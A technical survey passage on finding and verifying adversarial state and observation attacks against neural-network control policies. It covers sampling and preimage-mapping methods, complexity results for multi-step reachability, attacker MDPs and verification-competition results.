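On one two-input network, the true rate was 55.22%, and CountingProVe returned a range of 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With rougher settings, it took 32 seconds but returned a range of 19% to 84%. On the ACAS Xu networks, its ranges were 2.83 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours each. For network 3_3, the range was 0% to 2.54%, so four hours of counting did not establish whether the true rate was above zero, which the verifier had determined in 74 seconds.

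Plain random sampling estimates the rate more precisely than CountingProVe. For network 2_7, CountingProVe gave a range of 2.35% to 5.22% after 240 minutes. In the later enumeration paper, sampling a million random inputs gave an estimate of 2.65% in half a second, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points.

This speed doesn't contradict the hardness results, which concern exact counts and estimates correct to within a fixed factor. Even such an estimate would have to distinguish zero violations from one, and so decide whether an attack exists. Sampling guarantees only that the error is a small fraction of the whole box. That is usually enough to rank two policies by how often they fail on random inputs, but sampling doesn't map the failures and can miss the million corner pieces completely.

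### Boxes that are probably almost safe

The enumeration paper's method, ε-ProVe, builds a map by sampling. It draws n random points from a box and runs the network on each. If the outputs are all safe or all unsafe, it labels the box accordingly. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each piece, down to a minimum size ε.

The guarantee rests on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Suppose that less than a fraction R of a box is safe. Then the chance that n random points all turn out safe is less than Rⁿ. A box that passes the test is therefore at least a fraction R safe with confidence α, where

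1 − Rⁿ = α.

With R = α = 0.99, n must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.99) = 458.2, so 459 points are enough. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, which is why the method is fast. A map with many boxes needs more points per box, because the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once.

Up to 1% of a passing box's volume may still be unsafe, and a region of that volume can span a much larger share of each input's range. With two inputs, it can span 10% of each range. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, it can span 40%, and with 22 inputs it can span 81%.

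A much smaller region is also enough for an attacker. In the one-dimensional example, a budget of 0.132 allows states from 0.768 to 1.032. Those from 1.03125 upwards fail, and they make up 0.28% of the interval. There is about a 27% chance that 459 random points all miss them, and the method then labels the whole interval safe. Its guarantee still holds, since more than 99% of the interval is safe, but an attacker who pushes the state as far as the budget allows succeeds on the first try.

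In their experiments, the team used R = 99.5%, a total confidence of 99.9% and 3,500 points per box. For a two-input network, the map took 0.4 seconds and had 335 safe boxes covering 78.50% of the inputs. Exact counting had taken 234 minutes and gave a safe share of 79.1%. For ACAS Xu network 2_1, 2,462 boxes covered 97.47% of the inputs in 27 seconds, compared with a safe share of 99.25% estimated by sampling. For a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, 545 boxes covered 64.72% of the inputs in a minute, compared with an estimated safe share of 67.59%.

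The team then ran an exact counter on each of the 252 "safe" boxes from another two-input network. Two boxes contained violations, at rates of 0.03% and 0.05%. Both rates are well below the permitted 0.5%, but they show that a box labeled "safe" can contain real attacks.

Because ε-ProVe builds its map from a single sequence of cuts, the map can break into so many boxes that the computer runs out of memory. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, RF-ProVe, which trains many random decision trees on sampled inputs and collects the boxes that appear to contain only the target outputs. It then tests each box with fresh points drawn under the same sampling rule. The paper sets separate limits on the share of the target set that the map misses and the share of the map that lies outside that set.

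### Maps with proofs

Other researchers map the attack set with proven bounds. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to those outputs, so the preimage of the forbidden outputs is the one-step attack set. An inner approximation contains only members of the preimage, so every point in it is a proven attack. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage, so if it is empty, the policy is proven safe on the box.

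Both kinds start from straight-line bounds on each ReLU unit. For the one-dimensional policy at a true state of 0.6, with false readings x from 0.4 to 0.8, the readings that weaken the push to less than 0.9 are those below 0.45.

On this range the force is 2x − ReLU(2x − 1). The input to the ReLU runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so the unit is off for some readings and on for others. Its output lies between 0 and 1.5x − 0.6, the straight line joining its values at the two ends of the range. The force therefore lies between 0.5x + 0.6 and 2x. The force is certainly too weak where its upper bound is below 0.9, so the inner approximation is x < 0.45. It may be too weak where its lower bound is below 0.9, so the outer approximation is x < 0.6.

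The inner approximation happens to be exact here, while the outer one is four times too long. Cutting the range at 0.6 and recomputing the bounds shrinks the outer one to x < 0.5. Cutting it at 0.5 instead, where the unit switches on, makes both exact, because the unit is linear on each side.

With several inputs, each linear inequality cuts the box along a flat surface, leaving a polytope, a region with flat faces. Splitting the box into parts and bounding each part separately produces a union of polytopes that follows the true shape more closely.

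*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, which computes outer approximations of the preimage. It calculates a limit on how far the preimage can extend in a chosen direction and excludes everything beyond that limit. It also uses the condition on the output to tighten the bounds inside the network, which earlier fast methods could not do.

INVPROP was tested on a two-dimensional control system (position and speed) to find which states lead to an obstacle ten steps later. With 40 cuts, its outer approximation had 1.46 times the volume of the true set and took 18 seconds. The previous method took 43 seconds and overestimated the volume by a factor of about 4,000. For a drone model with six state variables, INVPROP took 214 seconds and produced a region more than 250 times smaller than the one the previous method found in 662 seconds.

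An intersection of such cuts is always a single convex region, so it fits scattered attacks poorly. In the one-dimensional example, Adv consists of two short intervals, one on each side of zero. The smallest convex set that contains both runs from −1.1 to 1.1, which is 16 times their combined length and includes the safest states. Dividing the input range first solves this, but Kotha and colleagues warn that their way of dividing it might not scale to many dimensions.

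*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both inner and outer approximations as unions of non-overlapping polytopes. It repeatedly splits the part of the box where the approximation is worst. The table gives its results for inner approximations. In each case the target was a chosen action or, for the images, the correct label.

| Task and method | Polytopes | Share of the target set covered | Time |
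|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (2 inputs), exact method | 13 | 100% | 3,175 s |
| Parking, PREMAP | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance, exact method | 131 | 100% | 6,363 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance, PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole (4 inputs), PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Moon landing (8 inputs), PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Rejoining a flight formation, PREMAP | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
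| Handwritten digit (784 pixels, each changed by up to 0.09), PREMAP | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

The figures for the first two tasks are averages over several cases. The exact method could not handle the three larger control networks. For those networks and the digit, the team stopped each run at a preset 75% coverage, so longer runs could achieve more. But a map covering 75% of the safe inputs does not separate the remaining quarter from the attacks. The polytopes are proven to lie inside the target set, while the coverage figures are estimates from random samples.

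The difficulty depends on how far the inputs can move as well as how many can move. In the digit task, all 784 pixels could move, but only slightly. When an attacker could set the pixels in an 8 × 7 patch to any value, PREMAP had covered only 21% of the safe inputs after 677 seconds. Large changes switch more units on and off, and each such unit loosens the bounds.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) sped up the method, mainly by improving how it chooses which unit to split on. They tested it on traffic-sign images with patches of 9 to 36 pixels and a ten-minute limit. On a fully connected network, the new version reached 90% coverage in 85% of cases, compared with 50% of cases for the earlier version. On a convolutional network, it did so in 70% of cases, compared with 36%.

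The improvement on the control tasks looks larger than it is. On the formation task, the new version covered 46.5% in ten minutes and the old version covered 0%, but Björklund and colleagues made both versions split on units. The old version had reached 75% on the same range in about three minutes when it split on inputs, which they acknowledge may suit this task better.

### Using an incomplete map

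In the newest work in this line, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) use an approximate map to speed up a proof. They train a second network to mark out a region of states as safe under a fixed controller. The claim is true only if every state in the region is safe and the controller's next step keeps the system inside the region. The states that break either condition form a violation set, and computing it exactly is #P-hard.

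Earlier work looked for these violations with a local search that follows the network's gradient. Such a search can miss the part of the space where violations remain and find none. The training loop then starts the slow formal verifier too early, the verifier finds a violation, and the cycle repeats. Clement and colleagues instead map the violation set approximately with random decision trees, sample points from the map, check each one exactly and retrain on the real violations. The exact check removes any harmless states on the map, so they waste only a little time. After several rounds without new violations, a verifier checks the entire region.

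They report shorter certification times on every benchmark and generally larger certified regions. They also used a certificate to override the controller of a small physical racing car on a previously unseen track, and recorded no safety violations. The formal proof applies to a neural network model of the car's dynamics, so it covers the real car only where the model is accurate.

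## Attacks on a policy acting over many steps

In the one-dimensional example, checking single decisions reveals no error between 0.7 and 1.1, because the policy correctly pushes towards zero with full force throughout that range. But the harm from a shift to 1.05 becomes clear only over several steps. The next two states are 1.1 and 1.2, and by the fifth step the state is 2.6.

If the environment is piecewise linear, a tester can treat the many-step question as a question about one deeper network. One step of the example computes 2x − clip(2x, −1, 1), and five copies in a row compute the state after five steps. The tester then asks whether any input from 0.7 to 1.1 gives an output of 2 or more. The five-step network has ten ReLU units instead of two. For a policy with 300 units and a run of 1,000 steps, the network would have 300,000.

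More steps can also break the attack set into more pieces. With the same physics, in which the next state is 2x + u, but with the one-unit policy u = −2·max(0, 2x − 1), states between 0 and 1 stay in that range. States below one half double, and those above it move to 2 − 2x. The starting states that end above 0.9 after one step form a single interval, from 0.45 to 0.55. After two steps there are two intervals, and the number doubles with each further step. After 20 steps there are 524,288, each about 0.0000002 wide. Together they still fill a tenth of the range, so random sampling finds one easily, but a list of them all would be very long even though the system has only one state variable.

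### How long the policy runs

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) determined how the difficulty of the yes-or-no question depends on the number of steps. The system has four state variables, each between 0 and 1, and a fixed ReLU network with at most four units in each hidden layer computes the next state from the current one. The question is whether some starting state in a given box leads into a given target region within T steps. If the box holds the shifted states and the target holds the unsafe ones, a "yes" means a state shift can make the policy fail.

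The difficulty depends on how T enters the problem:

| Step bound | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T in unary | NP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No bound | Undecidable |

If the number of steps is written in unary notation, which uses tally marks, 1,000 steps take 1,000 marks. The size of the problem then grows with the number of steps, so a polynomial-time method can simulate them all. This case corresponds to an ordinary test run of fixed length. The question is as hard as it was for a single decision, and anyone can still check a proposed attack quickly by running it.

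A controller that acts 100 times a second takes about 32 billion steps in ten years, a number with only 35 binary digits. Over such long runs, an attack is no longer a quick proof, because confirming it may require simulating every step. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time. This result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, because complexity theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve a NEXP-complete problem.

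Without a bound on the number of steps, no program can correctly decide in every case whether the system ever reaches an unsafe state. A program that tries longer and longer runs will eventually find an attack if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. The undecidability proof needs only one starting state, so the result holds even when the attacker has no shift to choose.

Deciding whether Xiong and colleagues' attack set is empty belongs in the first row of the table if the horizon is fixed and of ordinary length, and in the last row if a failure at any later time counts.

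A search through all the linear regions can take too long even when there are few state variables, because every step adds layers. With four inputs, four units per layer and 100 layers, the bound on its running time is already around 10²⁴⁰. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the cost of checking rises with depth or the number of steps, even in narrow networks.

Asking for a number instead of a yes-or-no answer doesn't remove the difficulty either. For any permitted error below 1/4, estimating the lowest output the system can reach, on a scale from 0 to 1, is provably NP-hard with a unary bound, NEXP-hard with a binary bound and undecidable with no bound. An optimiser can still lower a safety score, but no fast method can guarantee getting close to the lowest score on every system.

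The hardness also doesn't depend on the sharp corner in the ReLU function. For smooth alternatives such as tanh, Bournez and colleagues use networks of width six and relax the problem. The checker must answer "yes" if some run comes within a distance δ of the target and "no" if every run stays more than 2δ away, and it may give either answer in between. With a unary bound, this relaxed problem is still NP-complete.

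### A computation inside four numbers

The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing machines can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can, and no program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop.

The network stores a tape of 0s and 1s as a single base-4 fraction, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375 in decimal. To move to the next symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the first digit. The result is 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4, which stands for the remaining tape, 01. Fractions that begin with the digit 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that begin with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. A ReLU network can compute only continuous functions, so it needs the gap between these ranges to change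 its output from one answer to the other.

One state variable holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, a second holds the machine's internal state followed by the rest of the tape, and a third is scratch space. Almost every point in a box of starting states contains digits the encoding forbids, and so encodes no tape. A fourth variable starts at 0, rises as soon as the head reaches a forbidden digit, and never falls. The target region requires this variable to be 0, so a meaningless start never counts as an attack.

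This construction needs exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies any error by 4, so after 30 moves the error has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁸. An ordinary 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, so a real controller would have lost the tape's contents by then. A computer with finite memory has finitely many states, so without outside randomness its run must eventually repeat. This makes the question decidable in principle even without a step bound, although four 64-bit numbers allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations.

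The networks in the proof also push nearby states apart, whereas engineers usually design controllers to bring them together. Bournez and colleagues believe that the two upper levels of difficulty disappear if no step can increase the distance between two states, but leave this as an open problem. They also say that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

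### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang and colleagues write of observation attacks that, for a fixed policy, "finding an optimal adversary is not difficult". This is surprising because their attacker chooses a false reading at every step, which seems to make the search much larger than for a single shift. For a robot with 17 state variables, the attacker must choose 17,000 numbers over a run of 1,000 steps.

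Treating the attack as a control problem of its own avoids a search through whole sequences of false states. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, a decision-maker sees the state and picks an action, and fixed probabilities then determine the next state. The decision-maker receives a reward, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Zhang and colleagues add a set B(s), the false states that an attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. They call the result a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP).

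Once the policy π is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP:

- The attacker sees the true state s.
- The attacker's action is a false state ŝ from B(s).
- The policy reacts to ŝ, and the environment moves on from s.
- The attacker's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed.

Let V(s) be the total reward that the policy can expect from state s under the most damaging attack. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state through the values of the states that may follow it:

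V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the policy picks action a given ŝ, p gives the probability of the next state s′, and R is the policy's reward. A program can start with V = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.99, 688 passes reduce it to a thousandth of its initial value or less.

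Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three states arranged in a ring. In each state, the policy can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 for leaving the first state and 1 for every step it stays in the second or third. Without an attacker, the best policy leaves the first state and then stays where it is, for a total discounted reward of 100 at γ = 0.99. An attacker who can show this policy any state at any time can reduce the total to 0. When the policy is in the first state, the attacker shows it the second, so it stays and earns nothing. When it is in either of the other two, the attacker shows it the first, so it moves on and earns nothing. Finding this attack takes nine comparisons per pass, one for each pair of true and shown states.

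Small changes in single decisions can add up to a large loss. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this loss in terms of the total variation distance, which is the most that a false reading can change the probability of any set of actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 19,802 times that distance. No attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 100, so the limit is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy, any change of action counts as a distance of 1, so the limit is informative only if no false reading ever changes the action.

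### What "polynomial time" counts

McMahan and colleagues extend this approach to attackers who can change the state, the observation, the action, the reward or any combination of these. They divide each step into four stages, one for each kind of interference, and again obtain an MDP for the attacker. Its number of states is at most roughly the product of the numbers of states, observations, actions and rewards in the original system, so standard planning methods find an optimal attack in polynomial time. An attacker who doesn't know the policy or the environment can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

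All this is compatible with the hardness results because the two sets of results measure problem size differently. McMahan and colleagues count the states, whereas Bournez and colleagues count the symbols needed to write down the network, the box, the target and the step bound, and a short description can stand for a huge number of states.

The one-dimensional example is easy by either measure. A grid from −2 to 2 with steps of 0.01 has 401 states, and a budget of 0.2 allows at most 41 readings at each, so one pass of the Bellman equation takes about 16,000 comparisons. With ten such variables, there are about 10²⁶ states and up to about 10¹⁶ readings at each. The running time is still polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even with four variables, the network that imitates a Turing machine needs a grid that becomes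 four times finer with every move along the tape.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set up the same decision problem for the attacker but reach a less optimistic conclusion. They warn that training an optimal attack can be very complex, because the attacker has about as many actions as the system has states. One of their remedies is to shrink the state, for example by replacing the full image in the video game Pong with the positions of the ball and the two bats. The other is to train the attack with a reinforcement-learning method designed for continuous actions, which gives up the guarantee of finding the best attack.

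McMahan and colleagues prove that if both the environment and the policy are linear in a set of known features, the attacker's problem is also linear, and its difficulty depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. This result generally does not cover neural-network policies.

The Bellman equation also gives only one best attack, not the full set. In the ring, an attacker with three possible readings at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion sequences to choose from, and many of them may do serious damage. For a single state shift, however, if there are finitely many states and no randomness, a tester can find the full set by running the policy once from every state and recording which runs fail. So Xiong and colleagues' claim that the search is "in general intractable" depends on there being infinitely many states, or too many to check.

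### Why defence is harder

Finding a good policy is hard even by the generous measure that makes finding the attack easy. The attacker sees the true state, while the policy sees only what the attacker shows it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that finding a policy against even one fixed attacker means solving a partially observed MDP, in which the decision-maker has to act without knowing the state. According to *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, ordinary finite MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, but the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, includes all of NP.

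McMahan and colleagues prove that computing even an approximately best defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations. The attacker can plan in polynomial time, but the defender cannot unless P equals NP.

Zhang and colleagues show that in the ring, no policy based only on the current reading does at least as well as every other from all three starting states, so there is no best defence. A policy that flips a coin between staying and moving on earns 50 from every state, whatever the attacker shows it, while one that always stays earns 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first.

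If the policy sees the true state and the attacker can interfere only in other ways, a best defence can be computed in polynomial time in several settings. McMahan and colleagues tested attacks and a defence on a grid of 100 cells, some of them filled with lava. The policy earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered lava. The attacker could act only in two unguarded regions. The policy scored 3 without an attack, −100 when given false observations, and 0 when the attacker changed its position directly. An attacker could move the policy into lava, but the policy then left immediately, whereas false observations led it to walk into lava itself. A defence that accounted for the unguarded regions took a path between them and kept the score at 3.

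### Ten variables at once

Continuous states make it impossible to try every state, and the computation needed to try enough of them can grow very quickly with the number of variables. Suppose a system consists of ten independent copies of the one-dimensional example, each starting at 0.9 with a budget of 0.2 and running for five steps. The system counts as unsafe only if all ten copies are at 2 or beyond. An attack must then shift every copy to a value between 1.03125 and 1.1, which is 17.2% of the interval the budget allows. The attack set therefore fills 0.171875¹⁰ of the ten-dimensional box, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.

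A tester who tries random shifts needs about 44 million runs on average to find an attack, and has a 37% chance of finding none in that many runs. A grid with a step of 0.01 has 40¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁶. At a million runs a second, the random search takes less than a minute on average, while covering the grid takes more than 300 years. Each additional copy makes the random search about 5.8 times longer and the grid 40 times larger.

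Much of this difficulty arises because the tester learns only whether the whole system was "safe" or "unsafe". Shifting every copy to 1.1 succeeds on the first attempt, but a tester with only this feedback has no reason to start there. If the tester could see which copies failed, about six tries per copy would be enough on average, or fewer than 60 in total.

The number of variables alone doesn't make attacks rare either. If the system counts as unsafe when any one of the ten copies fails, about 85% of all shifts succeed.

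### How many runs a black-box search needs

A numerical score gives the tester more information than a yes or no, but only if nearby states have similar scores. The usual assumption is that the score is Lipschitz: when no variable changes by more than d, the score changes by at most L·d, for some constant L. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives a lower bound for searches that know only this. If each of n variables ranges from 0 to 1, a method that guarantees a score within ε of the lowest one needs, in the worst case, at least

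(L / 2ε)ⁿ

evaluations. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 evaluations for two variables and 10 billion for ten. For the simulated walking robot Walker2d, which has 17 state variables in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it would be 10¹⁷.

The proof uses an opponent who chooses the function only after the search has ended. The box is divided into pⁿ equal smaller boxes, and the opponent answers 0 to every query. If the search makes fewer than pⁿ queries, at least one small box contains none. The opponent can then place a dip of depth L/(2p) at the centre of that box without contradicting any answer or exceeding the permitted slope. Choosing queries at random barely helps, because if the dip is in a randomly chosen box, the chance that any of N queries lands in that box is at most N/pⁿ. Nesterov concludes that no method beats a uniform grid in the worst case.

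Running the policy for longer can raise the bound, because L can grow with every step. In the ten-copy example, distances from 1 double at each step, so a small change in the start can grow by a factor of 2ᵀ after T steps. If the tester rescales the 0.4-wide allowed interval to run from 0 to 1, L is 0.4 × 2ᵀ. For an error of 0.5, the bound is then about 10¹¹ runs after five steps and 10²⁶ after ten. These figures apply to a tester who knows only L and must be prepared for any function with that constant, but in the ten-copy system itself, a single try at the right corner finds an attack.

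Checking a function less awkward than the opponent's also takes fewer runs. If a run keeps a safety margin of m, no start within a distance of m/L can fail, so one run with a wide margin rules out failure across a whole region. The opponent prevents this by choosing a function whose score is the same everywhere except in one small dip.

A similar bound applies to solving the Bellman equation. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) studies decision problems with n continuous state variables and m continuous action variables. A query gives the cost of an action in a state and the probability density of one possible next state. Even when these quantities vary smoothly, computing the value of every state to within ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε²ⁿ⁺ᵐ queries. The proof divides all combinations of state, action and next state into small cells and makes a change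 only in cells that the method has not sampled, so the method cannot detect it.

For an attacker who chooses false readings, each of the attacker's actions is a state, so m equals n and the exponent is 3n. With ten variables, halving the permitted error would multiply the number of queries by 2³⁰, or about a billion. This assumes the attacker's problem is as varied as the general one. But a false reading matters only through the action it makes the policy take. Russo and Proutiere point out that when the policy is deterministic, an attacker can therefore evaluate the policy's actions instead of readings, which helps when there are far fewer actions than states.

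The bound applies to calculating how much damage the best attack can do from each state. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally claimed that it also applies to finding a nearly optimal rule for choosing actions, which here would be a nearly optimal attack. In *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* (2007), they acknowledged that their short argument for this was insufficient, though they still thought the claim was probably true.

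Both bounds assume the tester learns about the system one point at a time. A tester who has the policy's weights and a model of the environment can instead calculate what happens to a region of states at once.

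## Exact verification of a policy and what it costs

A verifier passes a box of inputs through the network layer by layer and compares the resulting outputs with the forbidden ones. One successful calculation covers every point in the box, including points no test run would reach.

### What each method can get wrong

An exact verifier is both sound and complete. Sound means that every policy it reports as "safe" is safe. Complete means that, given enough time and memory, it reports "safe" for every safe policy. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete.

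| Method | A report of "safe" | A reported attack | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | A proof | Real | Only if time or memory runs out |
| Certificate | A proof | Usually none offered | Possible even if the policy is safe |
| Adversarial search | Never justified | Real | Whenever the search finds nothing |

Some methods return a perturbation budget instead of a verdict. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) describes a method for finding the largest budget at which no attack succeeds. The method counts as sound if the budget it returns never exceeds the true maximum, and as complete to within a margin if that budget never falls below the maximum by more than the margin.

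### Bounding and splitting

The fastest exact verifiers first try a certificate that is quick to compute, and divide the problem only where that certificate fails. In the one-dimensional example, the policy pushes with force A − B − 1, where A = ReLU(2x + 1) and B = ReLU(2x − 1). Suppose the motor tolerates a force of up to 1.1, and the tester wants to prove that no reading from −1 to 1 makes the policy push harder than that. The true maximum force over this range is 1.

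The crudest approach bounds each unit separately. Unit A lies between 0 and 3 and unit B between 0 and 1, so the force is at most 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, a bound too loose to be useful.

Linear relaxation, the straight-line bounding that the mapping methods use, does better. The lower line doesn't have to be flat: as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes, the verifier can give it any slope α between 0 and 1. Here A is at most 1.5x + 1.5 and B is at least α(2x − 1), so

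force ≤ (1.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 2 at x = 1. With α = 0.75, it no longer depends on x and the bound is 1.25, the lowest any α can give. This is still above 1.1, so the verifier can't determine whether some reading breaks the limit or the bound is too loose.

It therefore splits the problem at x = 0.5, where B switches on. Below 0.5, B is off, and the upper line for A now limits the force to 1. Above 0.5, both units are on and the force is exactly 1. The force is below 1.1 in both parts, which completes the proof.

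Repeating these two moves gives branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual loop:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin by which the network meets the requirement.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. If it is negative, pick an undecided ReLU unit and create two new cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.

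The loop always ends because the bound is exact once every unit is fixed. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers recompute the bounds after each split to keep the number of cases down.

The order of the splits matters too. Suppose the verifier always used α = 0 and split the example at −0.5, where A switches on. Below −0.5 the force is −1, which closes that case, but above it the bound is still 2, so the verifier has to split again. Splitting on B instead would have completed the verification with one split. *Learning to Split* (2025) works through a similar choice between two units and uses reinforcement learning to pick the next unit to split.

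Ren and colleagues instead save time by fixing several units at once and then searching back for the point where the proof first succeeds. This works because the margin nearly always rises along a branch. On 500 image-classification problems, the method cut the average time by 17% to 30%. The tree sizes they list for their five networks range from 163 to 2,535 nodes, far below the more than one million combinations that even 20 undecided units allow.

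### The size of network that tools can check

An annual competition tests these methods on problems with a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (93.8%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding an attack.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
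|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

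Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit per problem. When Katz and colleagues introduced these problems, some took days and others never finished. Four tools also solved every problem whose network encodes a 3-SAT formula, the construction used in the hardness proofs. But these formulas have at most 100 variables, and ordinary SAT solvers can easily solve random formulas of that size.

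Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but some of its verification problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units fixed. The transformer problems let every pixel change and involve operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines.

The benchmark designers also chose the problems, so 93.8% doesn't estimate the chance of verifying a new policy. For the transformers, they removed problems that a simple method could settle. Another set of 60 problems was chosen to include many that α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds to solve or had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

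One entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. It searches for attacks and then computes bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 attacks, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It ran without a graphics processor and returned results on only some of the benchmarks, so splitting doesn't account for the whole gap in proofs.

Building a verifier also takes less effort than it used to. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

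### Errors in the verifier itself

A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if the program that implements it has a bug or rounds a number badly. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid attack to support it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one.

A false report of "safe" is harder to expose than a false attack. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported all 200 problems safe, while the overall winner reported 123 safe. No tool found an attack on any of the 200, so the organisers counted all of ACT's answers as correct. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with known attacks, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

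Another benchmark addresses this by hiding attacks where the usual gradient searches are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the benchmark's 60 problems. In the long term, the organisers want every "safe" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding can make it unclear even whether an attack succeeds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes attacks that broke the requirement on some hardware but not on other hardware. The 2026 rules therefore specified the software that checks attacks and required every attacking input to lie exactly within the allowed region.

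### Verifying a whole run

A state shift amounts to a new starting state, so a closed-loop verifier can handle it directly. The tester gives the verifier a box of starting states, and the verifier tries to prove that every run from the box stays safe for a chosen number of steps. If it succeeds, the box contains no attacks within that number of steps.

Bounds that are acceptable for one decision can become useless over several. In the one-dimensional example, where the next state is 2x minus the force, every run from a state between 0.4 and 0.6 reaches 0 within two steps. Suppose a verifier keeps only the range of x and the range of the force, and ignores the link between them:

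| Step | True range of states | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3.4 to 3.4 |

By the third step the calculated range includes unsafe states, though the real system is at rest. The verifier has included combinations that can't occur, such as a high x with a weak push. Practical tools avoid much of this error by storing the state and the force as formulas in the same variables, which preserves their dependence on each other from step to step.

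*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on the same 12 control systems as in 2025. The results are nearly unchanged, although one tool became much faster on several systems. The table shows a selection.

| System | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it safe |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 30 | Two tools proved the standard controller correct |
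| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Two tools proved it reaches and holds its altitude |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Three tools found an unsafe run |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool settled it |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 500 | One tool proved it for a smaller set of starts |

The 12 systems give 23 separate problems, and at least one tool settled 21 of them. Eight of those are aircraft encounters in which the tools fixed the pilot's response in advance, although the original problem allows several responses. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers.

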